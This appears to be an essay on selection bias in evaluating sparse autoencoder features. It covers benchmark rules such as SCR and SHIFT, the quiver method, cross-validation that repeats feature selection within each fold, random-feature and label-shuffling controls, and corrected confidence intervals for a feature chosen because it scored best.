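According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), SCR then removes gender if the probe's profession accuracy starts out lower than its gender accuracy, and otherwise removes profession. The removal is therefore always meant to raise the lower of the two accuracies, which can't be above 75%. If a probe trained on balanced data reaches 95%, there are always at least 20 points to recover.

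This rule makes the score more stable, but the benchmark therefore doesn't show how gender ablation affects a mildly biased profession probe. If such a probe matched profession 88% of the time and gender 62% of the time, removing gender could gain at most 7 points. The benchmark would instead remove profession, which could gain up to 33 points. Marks and colleagues' choice of layer for SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B also left more room for improvement.

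When describing how they chose classes, Karvonen and colleagues list four pairs of Amazon product categories, but they report results for only three. They don't explain why they left out industrial and scientific products versus toys and games. The omission could be harmless, but if they left the pair out because the ablation did badly on it, the reported results would be too favourable.

They also increased the number of ablated features until the scores of different SAEs differed significantly. This favours the conclusion that the score distinguishes between SAEs. If the SAEs did not really differ and a researcher tested five numbers of features, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one significant result could be as high as 23%. It would probably be lower in practice because the tests overlap, since a list of 50 features contains the list of 20.

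Selection can also work against SAEs. In an early version of its probing experiments, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tried five kinds of ordinary probe on each dataset and used the one with the best test score as the baseline, which made the baseline stronger than one a user could have picked in advance. In the final version, Kantamneni and colleagues chose among probes without looking at test scores, but they acknowledge using test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of features. This favours the SAEs, though probably only slightly, because the choices were based on averages over many datasets instead of being made separately for each one.

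The choice of baselines had a larger effect. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE probe access to every token but limited the baseline to the last one, the SAE probe won on 19.6% of 60 datasets. They then added a baseline that could also use every token, and for both the SAE probe and the baseline they chose between the last-token and all-token versions by validation score. The SAE probe's share of wins fell to 8.7%.

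### Repeating the selection inside each fold

Cross-validation is a standard protection against lucky results. The researcher divides the texts into, for example, five parts called folds, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set once. This works only if the researcher also selects the feature again each time, using only the four training folds.

Skipping this step can greatly inflate the reported accuracy. For example, if 131,000 features have nothing to do with gender, the one that best matches the labels on 100 texts, half of them about women, will still be right about 72% of the time by chance. If the researcher picks that feature first and then cross-validates only the small classifier on top of it, the result will still be about 72%, because the test texts helped to pick the feature. Selecting the feature again inside each fold would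 bring the average back to about 50%.

Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations and found that this kind of cross-fitting removed bias best when the candidates were similar. When one candidate was much better than the rest, the uncorrected score did best, because there was little bias to remove and the correction added noise. Cross-fitting is therefore the better choice for ten pronoun features of similar quality, but it matters less when only one of the ten is a pronoun feature and the rest are irrelevant.

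The selected features may differ between folds, so the cross-validated score measures the selection procedure rather than any particular list of features. If all the folds come from the source dataset, the score also measures performance only on that dataset. To test transfer, a researcher can use each dataset as a fold, choosing features on all the datasets but one and testing them on the one left out.

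### A third, untouched dataset

Researchers often use a second dataset to make further decisions, such as how many features to ablate or which of three feature lists to keep. Those decisions fit the list to the second dataset, so the score on that dataset is no longer a fair test of transfer. A third dataset gives a fair test if the researcher fixes the list first, runs the test once and reports the result whatever it is.

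The third dataset needs to be reasonably large. Hu and Tang found that 64 questions never used for selection were enough to remove the average bias in the reported gains, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Testing whether an ablation raised worst-group accuracy by 5 points would need many more examples, with enough of them in the smallest group.

Setting data aside makes the reported score less inflated but doesn't necessarily improve the choice. Hu and Tang tried a rule that selected a rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, the rule did no better on held-out questions than accepting whichever rewrite scored best. Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples for making the choice.

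### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues designed their main test around a practical question, which is whether access to SAEs would help someone who already has other methods. They call a person's set of available methods a quiver and each method an arrow. For each dataset, they first find the ordinary probe with the best validation score, $p_*$, and record its test score. They then add SAE probes to the set, choose again by validation score, and record the new winner's test score. The value of the SAE probes is

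$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(p'_*) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(p_*)$$

where $p'_*$ is the winner from the larger set.

This difference can be negative. Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe, so adding it lowers the result from 0.89 to 0.87. If the researcher chose by test score instead, the result would stay at 0.89. Choosing by test score can never make an extra method look harmful, because adding a score to a set can't lower its maximum.

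With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't meaningfully improve performance when training data were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. Kantamneni and colleagues note that adding several SAE probes at once gives them more chances to score best in validation by luck, which may put SAEs at a disadvantage. But SAE probes also did worse in a direct comparison that didn't use the quiver.

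For concept ablation, the candidate methods could include deleting gendered words, projecting out a gender direction and ablating SAE features. The researcher would choose the method that does best on source data and report its result on the target. If the target differs a lot from the source, a poor result could come from weak methods or from a validation set that favored the wrong one. Reporting every method's target score as well would help to separate these two causes. Someone with a fixed list of methods and no target labels still has to choose using source data.

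### Random features as a control

Ablating features can change a classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the concept, so researchers often ablate a random set of the same size for comparison. In the SHIFT experiment, ablating the random set had almost no effect. But this is a weak control, because most random features will be inactive on any given token, so zeroing them changes little. A fairer control would use random features that are active about as often, and as strongly, as the chosen ones.

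The features at the top of a ranking can be unusual. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much zeroing each one damages the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in an SAE trained from different random starting weights, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

They trace this to a single direction that accounts for nearly all the variation in the model's activations. Each SAE rebuilds that direction from a different handful of features, whose other components cancel out. Zeroing one of these features breaks the cancellation and causes a lot of damage, whatever the feature seems to represent. A random set would contain few such features, so it wouldn't show that the damage is unrelated to the concept.

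This problem depends on the language model. The top 50 features were more reproducible than the rest in both Gemma-2-2B, where 87% of them recurred, and Gemma-2-9B, where 92% did. A ranking by attribution to a gender probe may also avoid many of these features if they are equally active on texts about men and women. Even so, ablating features chosen in the same way for an unrelated label is a useful second control. Shan and Mueller made a comparison of this kind when they ablated education features and found that this also reduced gender bias.

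Shuffling the labels accounts for the number of features a researcher tried, which neither control does. The researcher assigns the gender labels to texts at random, repeats the entire search, including the choice of the best feature, and records that feature's score. Doing this a few hundred times shows how high the best feature scores by chance. If the best feature found with the real labels doesn't score clearly above that range, the search may have found only noise.

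### Confidence intervals for a winner

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is too narrow for a feature chosen because it scored best. If ten features are equally good and their errors are independent, the interval around the highest score contains that feature's true accuracy only about 78% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, widens every interval enough that all of them are likely to contain the true scores at once. The winning feature's interval is then valid however the researcher chose that feature. For ten features tested on 100 texts each, the interval extends about 11 points either side of the score instead of 8. The correction has to count every feature in the search, not only the finalists, so with 131,000 features the interval would extend about 20 points either side.

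Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction is less wasteful. It assigns most of the allowance for error to the candidates that could plausibly have been selected and very little to those far behind. If one feature stands out clearly, its interval is close to an ordinary one. If many are nearly tied, the interval is about as wide as one that covers all the candidates at once. The method doesn't require independent errors, so it can be used when many features respond to the same pronouns and are tested on the same texts.

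Some alternative methods calculate the interval conditional on this candidate having won. Zrnic and Fithian note that these intervals are often very wide when several candidates are close, and that the basic version produces intervals with infinite expected length.

All of these intervals describe the population the test texts came from. A corrected interval of 76% to 84% for a feature on web biographies accounts for luck in choosing the feature but not for the dataset-specific effect $D$, so the feature's accuracy on staff pages could be well outside that range. An interval for new datasets would require results from several datasets, with each dataset counted as one observation.

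### Reporting the first, the average and the best

Papers would avoid much of the confusion between these effects by reporting three results on the target dataset together: that of the feature ranked first on the source dataset, the average over all the candidates, and the best. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the target for three invented studies, each of which ablated five features one at a time.

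| Study | First-ranked on source | Average of five | Best on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 70% | 83% |
| B | 64% | 70% | 83% |
| C | 82% | 81% | 83% |

If each study reported only its best feature, the three would look identical. In study A, the feature ranked first on the source also works on the target, so frozen transfer succeeded. In study B, the SAE contains an equally good feature, but the one ranked first on the source works poorly on the target. In study C, all five features work, so the ranking hardly matters. With only five features, the difference between A and B could be due to chance, so a convincing study would repeat the comparison for other concepts or pairs of professions.

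Researchers also try several SAEs, layers and numbers of ablated features, and the same three numbers are useful for these choices. A paper should also state how many options its authors tried, including those they dropped early, because the best of 300 needs a much larger correction than the best of three, even if the scores are the same.
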